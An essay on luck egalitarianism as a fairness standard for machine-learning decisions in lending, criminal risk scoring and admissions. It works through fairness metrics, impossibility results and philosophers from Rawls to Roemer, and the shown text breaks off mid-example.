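# Luck egalitarianism as a standard of fairness for machine-learning decisions, and the limits of judging one decision at a time

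## Automated decisions and the problem of unchosen disadvantage

Luck egalitarianism is the view in political philosophy that it is unjust for anyone to be worse off than others through bad luck they did not choose, such as a poor family, a weak school or an inherited illness. The view holds that people can justly end up worse off through choices for which they are responsible, such as betting their savings on a horse. Philosophers call unchosen luck "brute luck" and distinguish it from "option luck", which is the result of a risk that a person knowingly took and could have declined.

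The philosophers who developed the view wrote about income, resources and welfare. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies when computer-made decisions about people are fair, have since borrowed it. The view appeals to them because many automated decisions sort people by facts that those people never chose. Researchers still draw on its sources. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, begins its account of equal opportunity with John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin, Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen.

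### How a prediction becomes a decision

A lender wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, an employer whether they will do the job well, and a university whether they will finish the degree. Each has a record of earlier borrowers, employees or students, with some features of each person (income, grades, past jobs) and the outcome. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the features to the outcome. The resulting model then gives each new applicant a score, often an estimate of the probability of a good outcome.

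To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a cut-off, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. On average, this lender profits only from applicants whose chance of repaying is above six in seven, or about 86%. The whole procedure, from features to score to cut-off to yes or no, is called a decision rule.

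A decision rule of this kind doesn't account for how applicants came to have their features, so even an accurate model can carry past disadvantage forward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a bank whose model has no access to race. The model will still tend to score Black Americans lower than white Americans, because they have less wealth and income on average. If past discrimination produced that difference, the bank's decision adds to the harm it caused.

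Credit scores provide good evidence of how far back the disadvantage can reach. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They studied VantageScore 4.0, a score from 300 to 850 that predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. Credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age to compute it. Even so, the average score is 630 for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes and 740 for those whose parents were in the top fifth. The gap between Black and white Americans is 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. This gap begins with missed payments in early adulthood, most commonly on phone, television and utility bills.

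To find out how much of this goes back to childhood, Bakker and colleagues compared people whose families moved between counties at different points in their childhood. They estimate that childhood exposure to a place explains at least 52% of the difference in missed payments between hometowns, and that adult income accounts for no more than a tenth of that effect. The causal estimate is for hometowns, and they call their extension of it to race and class suggestive. But people don't choose the county they grow up in, and it still affects their loan applications decades later.

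Better prediction would not help here. Among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind within four years, against 47% of white borrowers. The score therefore understates the difference in repayment, and correcting this would lower the scores of Black borrowers, which are already the lowest on average.

### Luck egalitarianism enters the fairness debate

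In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) asked what is wrong with a model's decisions if the model is accurate and nobody involved is prejudiced, and went through philosophers' accounts of discrimination to find an answer. On some accounts, the wrong is the decision-maker's hostility or contempt. A model has neither, though the people who built it may. On others, the wrong is judging individuals by generalisations about a group. By that standard, every statistical prediction would be wrong, and so would the ordinary job test, which relies on a generalisation from test scores to later performance. Binns concluded that "fairness" in machine learning is best read as a placeholder for a range of egalitarian concerns, including luck egalitarianism.

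Binns then applied the view to COMPAS, a tool that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but it does use facts such as belonging to a family, social circle or neighbourhood with higher rates of crime. Critics had objected to features like these because they correlate with race. The luck egalitarian objection is that people should not be worse off because of these things to the extent that they did not choose them, so it also covers a white defendant from such a family.

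Binns did not present luck egalitarianism as a rule to apply mechanically. People also seem to deserve protection from the disadvantages of some choices, such as staying in a high-crime neighbourhood to do good there. And data sets seldom include the information needed to determine what someone is responsible for, such as their life experience and personal development.

### An admissions example

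An invented case makes it possible to check each proposal by arithmetic. A university has 800 places and 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. Scores in group A are spread evenly from 40 to 80. Scores in group B are spread evenly from 60 to 100. The university applies one cut-off to everybody and sets it at 74, which exactly fills the places:

- In group A, 6 of the 40 points in the range lie above 74, so 15% get in, or 150 people.
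- In group B, 26 of the 40 points lie above 74, so 65% get in, or 650 people.

Suppose the gap comes entirely from schooling. Talent is distributed the same way in both groups, but the applicants in group A went to worse schools, which they did not choose, and this lowered their scores by 20 points on average. No real admissions office knows the cause of a gap this precisely, but the assumption avoids a dispute about natural talent. As Binns (2020) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, some egalitarians treat natural talent as luck, while others let people keep its rewards. Bad schooling in childhood is unchosen on either view.

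To test accuracy, suppose that each score is also the applicant's true percentage chance of finishing the degree, so that 70 out of 100 people with a score of 70 would finish, whichever group they belong to. The worse schooling then lowers people's chances of finishing as well as their scores. The base rate, the share of a group that would finish, is therefore 60% in group A and 80% in group B.

### Three measures of fairness

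Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for the fairness of a decision rule, most of them variants of three. Here G is a person's group, D = 1 if the university admits the person, and Y = 1 if the person would finish the degree.

*Statistical parity* requires the same rate of admission in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

With 800 places, this would mean 400 from each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to this requirement. A university could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it admitted the same percentage of each. The requirement also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A rule that admitted exactly the people who would finish would take 60% of group A and 80% of group B, and so would fail the test.

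*Equalized odds* is the measure that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead. Among people who would finish, the chance of admission must be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who would not:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

The probability is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so equalizing one also equalizes the other. Hardt and colleagues also offered a weaker version, "equal opportunity", which requires only equal true positive rates.

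*Predictive value parity* turns the condition around. Among people who receive the same decision, the same share must go on to finish, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = B), for d = 1 and d = 0

The idea is that a "yes" or a "no" should carry the same information about anyone who gets it. The common cut-off of 74 produces these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
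| Admitted, out of all applicants | 15% | 65% |
| Admitted, out of those who would finish | 19% | 71% |
| Admitted, out of those who would not finish | 9% | 42% |
| Would finish, out of those admitted | 77% | 87% |
| Would finish, out of those rejected | 57% | 67% |

So the rule fails all three tests. The cut-off makes it fail predictive value parity even though the scores are exactly right for everybody. Successful applicants from group A all score between 74 and 80, while those from group B score up to 100, so a "yes" covers a different range of scores in each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) states that a single cut-off generally breaks this kind of parity even when the scores are the true probabilities.

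### Why two of the measures conflict

The university could easily find a rule that satisfies statistical parity, but no rule would let it satisfy both equalized odds and predictive value parity. This result came out of the argument over COMPAS.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups. Both had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why error rates could differ between the groups even when predictive value was the same.

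The proof is short. Take a group with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Out of the whole group, the rule correctly admits a share p × TPR and wrongly admits a share (1 − p) × FPR. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of admitted people who would finish. Then the ratio of wrong to right admissions is (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

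Suppose both groups have the same PPV and the same TPR. Then only p / (1 − p) can differ on the right, so if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must too. In the admissions example, p / (1 − p) is 1.5 for group A and 4 for group B. Any rule that equalized PPV and TPR would therefore give group B a false positive rate about 2.7 times as high as group A's.

When base rates differ, the two measures cannot both hold unless a rule gets every case right or every case wrong. A rule that admits nobody who would drop out does make both sides of the equation zero, whatever the base rates. But predictive value parity also covers rejected applicants, and the rule fails there unless it also admits everyone who would finish. In the Florida data on COMPAS, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. As Chouldechova observes, error rates therefore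 had to differ in some way at any cut-off where the label was equally predictive.

Using scores instead of yes-or-no decisions does not remove the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of those given a 70% chance have the outcome. They proved that, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, such scores cannot also have the same average in both groups among people who have the outcome and the same average in both groups among people who do not. Scores can come close to meeting all these conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to software.

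Credit scores show that a real system can fail in both directions at once. The borrowers described above all had scores of 650 but missed payments at different rates, and by that test the score favours Black borrowers. It penalises them when the comparison is limited to people who pay on time. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless records before and after, Black consumers' scores were on average more than 30 points lower than white consumers'.

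### One decision or many

The theorem applies only when base rates differ, so it does not support the claim, sometimes made, that fairness is impossible. In the admissions example, unequal schools produced that difference. If both groups had gone to equally good schools, their scores would have matched, and a common cut-off would have satisfied all three measures. Binns drew a similar lesson from COMPAS in 2017, arguing that part of the answer to the dilemma lies in the history that made the base rates differ.

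The three measures cannot reflect that history. Hardt and colleagues call measures of this type "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of group, outcome and prediction. If the applicants in group A had gone to the same schools as everyone else and had freely decided to study less, every figure in the table could be the same. A luck egalitarian would judge the two cases very differently, and Binns (2020) argues that an admissions panel also needs a view about why the groups differ before it can choose a measure. A panel that blamed structural discrimination might reasonably adopt statistical parity, or count a test score of 1500 from the disadvantaged group as equal to 1600 from the other.

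Even a panel that understood the causes correctly would be looking at only one round of admissions. The usual mathematics encourages this because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, it treats the population as fixed and assumes that the prediction does not influence the outcome. But earlier decisions about school funding and school places helped determine group A's scores, and employers will later sort the same people by whether they have a degree. Binns asked in 2017 whether a decision-maker should weigh only the benefits and harms of the decision at hand, or also those that people face elsewhere, along with past and future injustices.

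## The luck egalitarian case, and the stretch of life it covers

Binns's question of whether to weigh one decision or a whole history also came up in the philosophy Binns drew on. Whether a person counts as unlucky depends partly on how much of their life one looks at. The philosophers behind luck egalitarianism disagreed about how much to look at, and about what people should have equal amounts of.

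### Rawls's two lotteries

The luck egalitarian case starts from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls described a society in which everyone has the same legal right to compete for every position, and selectors choose on merit alone. He called this a system of natural liberty and thought it unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains that Rawls compared each person's start in life to the results of two lotteries. The social lottery determines a person's family and class, and the natural lottery determines their biological potential. Nobody deserves what they draw in a lottery, so nobody can appeal to merit to justify the advantage it gives them.

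The university in the admissions example would fit into this society quite well, because it holds everyone to the same cut-off of 74 and admits on scores alone. Rawls would object to the loss of 20 points that applicants in group A suffered at school, before they applied.

Rawls's remedy was the difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they leave the worst off as well off as possible. Talented people may profit from their talents on terms that also help those who did badly in the lotteries. How people became worst off makes no difference under this principle, so someone who gambled away their savings counts the same as someone with a serious inherited illness. Luck egalitarians kept Rawls's idea of the lotteries but wanted a theory that could distinguish between these two people. Some Rawls scholars think luck egalitarians exaggerated the role of luck in his book.

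Rawls opposed rewarding effort because he thought that people's natural abilities and the alternatives open to them influence how hard they try, and that nobody could work out how much of their effort to discount for this. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, found this hard to reconcile with what Rawls wrote about tastes. Rawls had compared a person content with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines. He denied that the wine lover has a claim to more income, because citizens have some part in forming their own preferences. Cohen asked why, if people are partly responsible for both their efforts and their tastes, effort should earn no reward while people with expensive tastes bear the full cost of them.

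### Dworkin on gambles and insurance

Ronald Dworkin brought choice into the theory in 1981, in a two-part article called "What Is Equality?". *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes him as saying that the distribution of resources should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". On this view, one person may end up richer than another because they saved more, bought cheaper things or chose more profitable work, but not because of inborn talent or good health.

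The distinction between option luck and brute luck comes from this article. A lottery win is good option luck, and blindness from a genetic condition is bad brute luck.

Dworkin let the results of gambles stand because he thought people should bear the consequences of the life they decide to lead. People who choose a safe life give up the gains that tempt others to gamble. Gamblers keep the chance of those gains and accept the risk of losing, so taxing winners to refund losers would spare gamblers the consequences of their own choice.

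Insurance connects the two kinds of luck. Suppose someone declines affordable insurance against blindness and later goes blind. The blindness is still bad brute luck, but the fact that they are poorer than people who bought the insurance is option luck, because the person gambled on not needing it.

People born blind never had the chance to insure against blindness. For them, Dworkin proposed a hypothetical insurance market, which Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explain. It starts with an estimate of how much cover the average member of society would have bought against a condition if nobody knew who had it. The state then collects the premiums from everyone and pays the benefits to those who have the condition. As an invented example, if one person in 100 were born blind and the average person would have bought cover of $30,000 a year, a tax of $300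 a year on everybody would pay for it.

The notes for a later run of the course, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), raise two objections. First, a person born blind never considered buying a policy, so it is unclear how one could turn their brute luck into option luck. Second, the average person might buy much less coverage than a disabled person needs for housing, food and clothing, which is awkward for a theory that treats everyone's life as equally important.

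Philosophers often call Dworkin a luck egalitarian, but he did not favour the label. His insurance scheme fits it awkwardly because it pays people only what the average person would have insured for, which may leave some worse off than others through bad brute luck.

### When a loss counts as luck

Philosophers distinguish a thin notion of luck from thicker ones. In the thin sense, something is a matter of luck for a person if they are not morally responsible for it. Thicker notions add an account of what makes people responsible, such as choice or control.

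If two friends with $10,000 each bet all of it against each other on a coin toss, one leaves with $20,000 and the other with nothing. The thin notion of luck can't settle whether the loser had bad luck, because it doesn't include an account of responsibility. On a choice-based account, people are responsible for what results in the right way from their choices. The loser chose the bet and knew the odds, so the loss is not luck in the sense that matters for justice. On a control-based account, people are responsible only for what they control. Neither friend controlled the coin, so the loss is bad luck.

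Most luck egalitarians would let the result of the bet stand. But Shlomi Segall and other "all-luck egalitarians" consider it as unjust as an inequality from brute luck, since the loser is responsible for betting but not for how the coin landed. They can still think that the state should not interfere.

A woman who inherits a gene that makes her go blind at 30 neither chose nor controlled her blindness, so it counts as luck on both accounts. The only complication is whether she could have insured against it. That complication does not arise for applicants in group A, because children cannot insure themselves against a bad school. The points they lost are therefore brute luck on both accounts.

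Many cases lie between the coin and the gene. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, imagines travellers in a storm who can stop or go on, with the same chance of being struck by lightning either way. They choose with full information, but a strike is still plainly brute luck because neither choice would have changed the risk. The test is therefore whether the person could have avoided the risk, and Vallentyne applies it to the person's whole life. A borrower who has no escape on the day the loan shark comes to break his legs could still have avoided the risk by refusing the loan.

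People can also influence a risk without avoiding it altogether. Suppose someone can choose between a 50% chance of a prize and a 50.00001% chance. It would be strange if that tiny difference turned the whole result into option luck. A farmer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article has a similar choice, between a 75% risk of losing the crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. Whichever the farmer chooses, a lost crop is mostly brute luck. Vallentyne concludes that the distinction between brute luck and option luck is a matter of degree, and doubts that anyone has a plausible way to measure the degrees. This is a problem for any method that classifies each fact about a person as either choice or circumstance.

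Luck egalitarianism also faces the problem of free will. If people are responsible only for things whose causes they are also responsible for, then every choice traces back to causes from before their birth, and everything is luck. Luck egalitarianism would then require equal outcomes for everybody. Cohen admitted that egalitarians might be stuck with this problem and called it "just tough luck". But he thought they could do without a sharp line between choice and luck. For instance, the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they can complain about the result.

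### What people should have equal amounts of

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts liberal theories by whether they treat people's preferences, abilities or holdings of land as morally arbitrary. Dworkin treated abilities as arbitrary but generally held people responsible for their preferences. Cohen and Arneson both thought he was wrong about what counts as arbitrary, Arneson in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989).

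Dworkin and Arneson both treat inborn talent as luck, but it is surprisingly hard to say what follows from this. Suppose that everyone starts adult life with an equal share in everyone else's working time. A gifted surgeon who wants her own time back must buy it at the high price her work commands, while a person with few skills can buy his back cheaply. Her talent therefore puts her at a disadvantage. Dworkin noticed this problem, called it "the slavery of the talented" and rejected the scheme. Arneson took it as a reason to stop counting resources and look at how well people's lives can go.

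Arneson argued that people should have equal *opportunity* for welfare, not equal welfare. He defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after careful thought with full information. If two people with equal prospects gamble and one loses, or one of them gives up comfort to save the whales, the resulting inequality needs no correction. The same is true if one of them deliberately acquires an expensive taste.

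Cohen preferred "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both welfare and resources. He chose "access" because people who are weak or slow may have the same opportunities as others, in the ordinary sense, but be unable to use them. His test is whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage or could now overcome it.

Cohen compared the theories by means of some invented people and one borrowed from Dickens. On his reading, they have these implications:

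| Person | Dworkin | Arneson | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis has trained himself to need plovers' eggs and old claret | No extra money | No extra money | No extra money |
| Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and can't help hating fishing, which he can | No subsidy | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| Tiny Tim can't walk but is very happy | Wheelchair | No wheelchair | Wheelchair |
| A man moves his arms easily but has severe pain afterwards | No medicine | Medicine | Medicine |

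Paul's case best shows where Cohen and Dworkin disagree. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and hates fishing. He has as much money as Fred, who loves fishing, and could afford to fish just as often. Dworkin considers resources equal if nobody would prefer another person's bundle, and Paul would not prefer Fred's. Cohen replies that Paul never chose to hate fishing, and that a taste can be bad luck just as a weak body can. Dworkin would make an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, but Paul may be happy to love photography and regret only that it costs so much.

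I find Cohen's reply to Dworkin convincing, but his own theory has trouble with religion. Most believers did not choose their faith, yet it would be absurd for them to demand compensation for the guilt it makes them feel. T. M. Scanlon raised this kind of case, and Cohen changed his view in response, so that a burden no longer counts as bad luck if the person would choose to keep it. Cohen also conceded that he could not say systematically what counts as an advantage. Arneson answered the case of Tiny Tim in a 1995 postscript, explaining that he had meant an objective kind of welfare that does not depend on a person's attitudes, so a cheerful disposition need not disqualify anyone from help.

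None of this shows that equality is the right starting point. Susan Hurley imagined two castaways, one on a fertile island and one on a barren one, and a stranger who delivers enough fertilizer to make them equally well off. Neither castaway controlled the delivery, so their equality is as much a matter of luck as their inequality was. The aim of removing luck therefore can't by itself justify equality. Luck egalitarians can reply that they take equality as the default and use luck to decide which departures from it are unjust. That position is coherent, but it gives a reader who rejects the default little reason to accept it. Arneson wrote that his article was addressed to egalitarians and not to their opponents.

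### Equal starts and whole lives

Dworkin rejected what he called the starting-gate theory, on which people begin with equal resources and the market determines everything afterwards. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dworkin wrote that people's wealth should reflect their choices "at any point in their lives", and that it should not differ because of inherent capacities or chance. Differences in talent continue to affect people's earnings for decades, so one equal division at the beginning could not satisfy both principles for long.

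Arneson compares people's opportunities over their whole lives. A person entering adulthood faces some choices, each choice leads to possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to further choices. These form a decision tree in which each branch is a complete possible life. Arneson adds up the expected welfare along each branch and ranks the branches. Two people have equal opportunity when their best possible lives are equally good, their second-best lives are equally good, and so on down the ranking.

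He adds that identical options are not enough if one person finds it much harder to work out the best choice or resist temptation, and is not responsible for that difficulty. Society might compensate with warning signs at cliff edges or compulsory saving for old age.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference it makes to compare whole decision trees. At 18, Ruth and Sam can each start work or take a two-year course. At 20, anyone who took the course can choose between an apprenticeship and a degree. Ruth's parents would support her through the course, but Sam's can't support him, so he would have to work nights for two years, which would lower his welfare by 20 points.

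```
Ruth --+-- start work ------------------------------> 30
       |
       +-- course (cost 0) ---+-- apprenticeship ---> 40
                              |
                              +-- degree -----------> 60

Sam ---+-- start work ------------------------------> 30
       |
       +-- course (cost 20) --+-- apprenticeship ---> 40 - 20 = 20
                              |
                              +-- degree -----------> 60 - 20 = 40
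```

If both have taken the course, Ruth and Sam have the same options at 20: from then on, an apprenticeship is worth 40 to either of them and a degree is worth 60. An observer who looked only at this choice would find nothing wrong. Over the whole tree, however, Ruth's possible lives are worth 60, 40 and 30, and Sam's are worth 40, 30 and 20, so his best, middle and worst lives are each worth less than hers. A grant that spared Sam the night work would make the two trees identical. A university that treated them alike at 20 would leave the gap unchanged.

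The observer could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ruth and Sam both have Ruth's tree, but Sam starts work at 18, knowing what he is giving up. At 20 Ruth can take a degree and he can't. Arneson would say that they still have equal opportunity "in an extended sense", because their options were equal at one time and only Sam's voluntary choice made them unequal later. So knowing whether people's options are equal at 20 isn't enough to determine whether their situation is fair.

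Vallentyne thinks that Arneson's comparison of ranks asks for too much, because a slightly worse best life might come with a better second-best life. He would weight each possible life by the chance that the person ends up living it, given how they tend to choose. Suppose that Ruth and Sam are each 80% likely to take the course and, if they do, 75% likely to go on to a degree. With Sam's original tree, the sums are:

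Ruth: 0.8 × (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40) + 0.2 × 30 = 50

Sam: 0.8 × (0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20) + 0.2 × 30 = 34

Expected value is only an illustration here. Vallentyne leaves room for people who would accept a lower average in return for less risk.

### Bad luck after a fair start

Now suppose that Ruth and Sam have identical trees and make equally sensible choices, and then lightning strikes Sam. In 1989 Arneson wrote that any inequality after equal opportunity is due to factors within each person's control. In the postscript he called that claim "obviously false" and separated two ideals. Under "true" equal opportunity, people who behave as prudently as anyone could reasonably expect have the same *expected* welfare. Under "strict" equal opportunity, they end up with the same *actual* welfare. The result of the lightning strike violates only the strict version.

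An example from Brian Barry counts against the weaker ideal. In a society with great inequalities between rich and poor families, researchers discover that nurses have secretly shuffled newborn babies at random for years, so every baby had the same prospects at birth. Arneson thought this society would be far from just, though somewhat more just than the same society without the shuffling. The strict ideal also faces an objection, because two people with identical prospects who gamble against each other violate it as soon as one of them wins. Arneson called the choice between the two versions "a tricky matter" and did not settle it.

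Vallentyne defends equal prospects at the start. Suppose everyone faces a 90% chance of 100 units of advantage and a 10% chance of nothing. The state could compensate the unlucky, but the administration would cost so much that everyone would end up with 10 units. Compensation would cut everyone's expected advantage from 90 to 10, so people choosing for themselves in advance would turn it down, as they turn down overpriced insurance. Vallentyne therefore holds that justice requires compensation for later bad luck if and only if it makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable. Compensation often does this, because most people dislike risk.

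The same reasoning leads Vallentyne to support compensating some losing gamblers. Suppose that people can explore for water, with an 80% chance of finding 10 units and a 20% chance of finding nothing, or stay at home with a certain 7 units. Exploring yields 8 units on average, but the people are cautious and all stay at home. The state announces that it will take 2 units from each successful explorer and give 8 to each unsuccessful one. Everyone now explores and ends up with 8. Vallentyne sees no injustice in this, so long as people know the rules before they choose.

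Barry's nurses remain a problem for Vallentyne. He admits that common sense supports Barry, but replies that caste systems usually waste talent and so give everyone worse prospects than some alternative would. This makes the injustice of a caste lottery depend on its inefficiency. If the lottery were efficient, Vallentyne would have to accept a society in which a draw at birth decides everything. I think most people attracted to the theory by Rawls's two lotteries would reject such a society.

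### Second chances

Arneson and Vallentyne both let people's responsible choices reduce their later options. Fleurbaey (2005), in *Freedom with forgiveness*, argues for giving people a fresh start when they come to think they mismanaged their resources earlier in life. His main case is the regretful spendthrift, whose fresh start requires taxing people who were frugal all along, which looks unfair to them. Fleurbaey answers that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with the theory of equal opportunity.

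In the earlier version of the case where Sam had the same tree as Ruth, he started work at 18. If he regrets this at 30, Arneson's theory gives him no claim to another chance at a degree, but Fleurbaey's principle does give him one. The answer may also depend on why he regrets it. Fleurbaey's chapter *Fresh starts* distinguishes between regret caused by learning something and regret caused by a real change in preferences. Sam may have found out that the work was worse than he expected, or he may have come to want a different life.

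People who expect forgiveness may spend freely, or pretend to have regrets in order to get it. Fleurbaey's analysis allows for such pretence and still finds a significant difference between forgiving and unforgiving policies. The best policy in his model also restricts early decisions, for example through compulsory saving, so that people have less freedom when young but more later.

Fleurbaey has also defended helping people who end up very badly off after a bad gamble, such as a motorcyclist who is seriously injured while riding without a helmet. A follower of Dworkin could answer that we owe the motorcyclist charity, not justice. That answer is less convincing for someone who made a single bad decision at 18 and has to live with it for fifty years.

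### What this means for a single selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* distinguishes two meanings of equal opportunity. The first is a constraint on how selectors choose among applicants, and the second is a condition of society as a whole in which the wrong factors do not determine how well people's lives go. One can be met without the other, as with Sam and Ruth at 20. They can also depend on each other. Someone might hold, for example, that universities should admit the best-qualified applicants only if all applicants had equal opportunities to become qualified.

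The theories above are mainly about the condition of society, and none of them treats a single selection as all that matters. Arneson and Vallentyne compare complete possible lives. Dworkin and Cohen look at what people have at a given time, but judge it by the choices and luck that produced it. Fleurbaey models decisions about education, work and saving over a lifetime. So if a rule for admissions or lending takes people's circumstances as given and ignores what happens to them afterwards, the fault is in how the theory was turned into a rule, and these philosophers could criticize it too.

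Vallentyne's version looks at whole lives only as prospects from the start. This makes it more vulnerable than the others to the objection that later institutions can turn equal prospects into a caste system, because the objection applies to his theory itself. The choice of starting point matters too. Arneson starts at adulthood, so a bad school counts against a society because its pupils have worse options at 18. Vallentyne finds this starting point implausible, since it could leave out people who never become capable of rational choice, and he also considers starting when a person first becomes sentient.

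In Vallentyne's trees, other people's decisions appear as chance events in a person's life. For an applicant with a score of 70, the university's cut-off is one of these events. The university could make up for some of what the schools did by lowering the cut-off for group A, but the value of doing so depends on the rest of the tree, including how employers treat the degree.

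## Ranking people within their group, and turning the ranking into a test for classifiers

In the 1990s John Roemer, an economist at Yale, worked out a formula for how far the university should lower its cut-off for group A, which none of these philosophers did. Researchers in algorithmic fairness later based a test for classifiers on this formula.

### Effort as a rank within a type

In *Equality of Opportunity: A Progress Report*, Roemer (2002) traces a person's result, such as their wage or lifespan, to circumstances, effort and policy. Effort covers everything society holds people responsible for, and policy is whatever an authority can change, such as a school budget or a cut-off. People with the same circumstances form a type.

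But circumstances also affect effort. Suppose a planner counts years of schooling as effort. Even if schools spend $5,000 on every pupil, poor children will tend to leave earlier than rich ones. Rewarding each extra year equally would partly penalise poor children for growing up poor.

No pupil is responsible for how long the other children of their type stay at school. Roemer concluded that the distribution of effort within a type is a fact about the type, and that a measure of individual effort has to adjust for it. His rank rule therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their own type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person with an effort of 1.25 would be at the top of the disadvantaged type but only at the 25th percentile of the advantaged type. Roemer would say that this person tried very hard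 if they belong to the disadvantaged type, but not if they belong to the advantaged one.

In symbols, let F(e) be the share of a type whose effort is at most e. A person with effort e then has the rank π = F(e), which runs from 0 to 1. Write v(t, π, φ) for the result that a person of type t at rank π gets under policy φ. Opportunities are equal when, for any two types s and t,

v(s, π, φ) = v(t, π, φ) at every rank π

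Applying this requires data only on results, not on effort. If a policy treats everyone of a type alike, and more effort always brings a better result, then the person at the 60th percentile of effort within a type is also at the 60th percentile of results within that type. Opportunities are therefore equal when every type has the same distribution of results.

This shortcut counts luck, and any circumstance missing from the list, as effort. Roemer calls it a politically conservative assumption because it attributes too much to effort and so compensates disadvantaged types too little. Whether any data could identify effort correctly is disputed. Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts found how much a missing circumstance can matter in a study of American men who were at school in the late 1960s. They sorted the men into four types by their parents' education and calculated how to divide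 a school budget of $2,500 per pupil to equalize wage prospects across the types. Each pupil in the least advantaged type would have received $5,360, and each in the most advantaged $1,110. This would hardly have changed racial inequality, since Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth in the data would have fallen only from 38.1% to 35.3%.

### Two cut-offs for the admissions example

In the admissions example, an applicant at rank π has a score of 40 + 40π in group A and 60 + 40π in group B. Applicants at the same rank are always 20 points apart, which is exactly what the worse schools cost group A. Equal results at equal ranks means that the university must admit everyone above the same rank in both groups. With 800 places for 2,000 applicants, it takes the top 40% of each. The cut-offs are 64 for group A and 84 for group B, and they have these effects:

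| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, out of all applicants | 40% | 40% |
| Admitted, out of those who would finish | 48% | 46% |
| Admitted, out of those who would not finish | 28% | 16% |
| Would finish, out of those admitted | 72% | 92% |
| Would finish, out of those rejected | 52% | 72% |

The rule satisfies statistical parity but fails equalized odds and predictive value parity. It is stricter than statistical parity because it forbids a university from drawing lots within each group, which could also achieve parity. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ranking people, gives selecting from the top of separate lists as an example of a luck egalitarian approach.

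Someone from group A with a score of 65 now gets in ahead of someone from group B with 83. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) calls this kind of comparison an "apples and oranges problem". The rank rule is also worse for the university, because only 656 of the 800 students would finish, compared with about 681 under the common cut-off of 74.

Roemer thinks that fairness to applicants should sometimes give way to other concerns. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2024), he argues that medical schools should consider both merit and opportunity in admissions, but that the examination to become a surgeon should depend on merit alone, because patients bear the consequences. If admitting disadvantaged students lowered the quality of surgery, he would conclude that the remedy for their disadvantage had to begin at an earlier age.

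In the same article, Roemer holds that children are not responsible for what they do before an age of moral consent, which he suggests setting at 16. Everything they did before then counts as circumstance. This is a problem for the admissions example, because an 18-year-old applicant's score depends heavily on what happened before 16. An applicant's rank within group A would then mostly reflect circumstances that the university had not listed, such as a parent's illness or one very good teacher.

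### Can a whole group try less hard?

The rank rule would produce the same two cut-offs even if the schools had been equally good and the applicants in group A had cared less about studying. Roemer defends this by arguing that people's circumstances largely determine their beliefs and preferences, so individuals should not be held responsible for differences between whole types.

Hild and Voorhoeve (2004), in *Equality of Opportunity and Opportunity Dominance*, use an invented example about smoking to show how this can go wrong. They suppose that people are responsible for how much they care about their health, but not for having seen a misleading advertising campaign for cigarettes. The population falls into three equal parts:

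- people who did not see the campaign and care little about their health, who smoke 10 to 20 cigarettes a day
- people who did not see it and do care, who smoke up to 5
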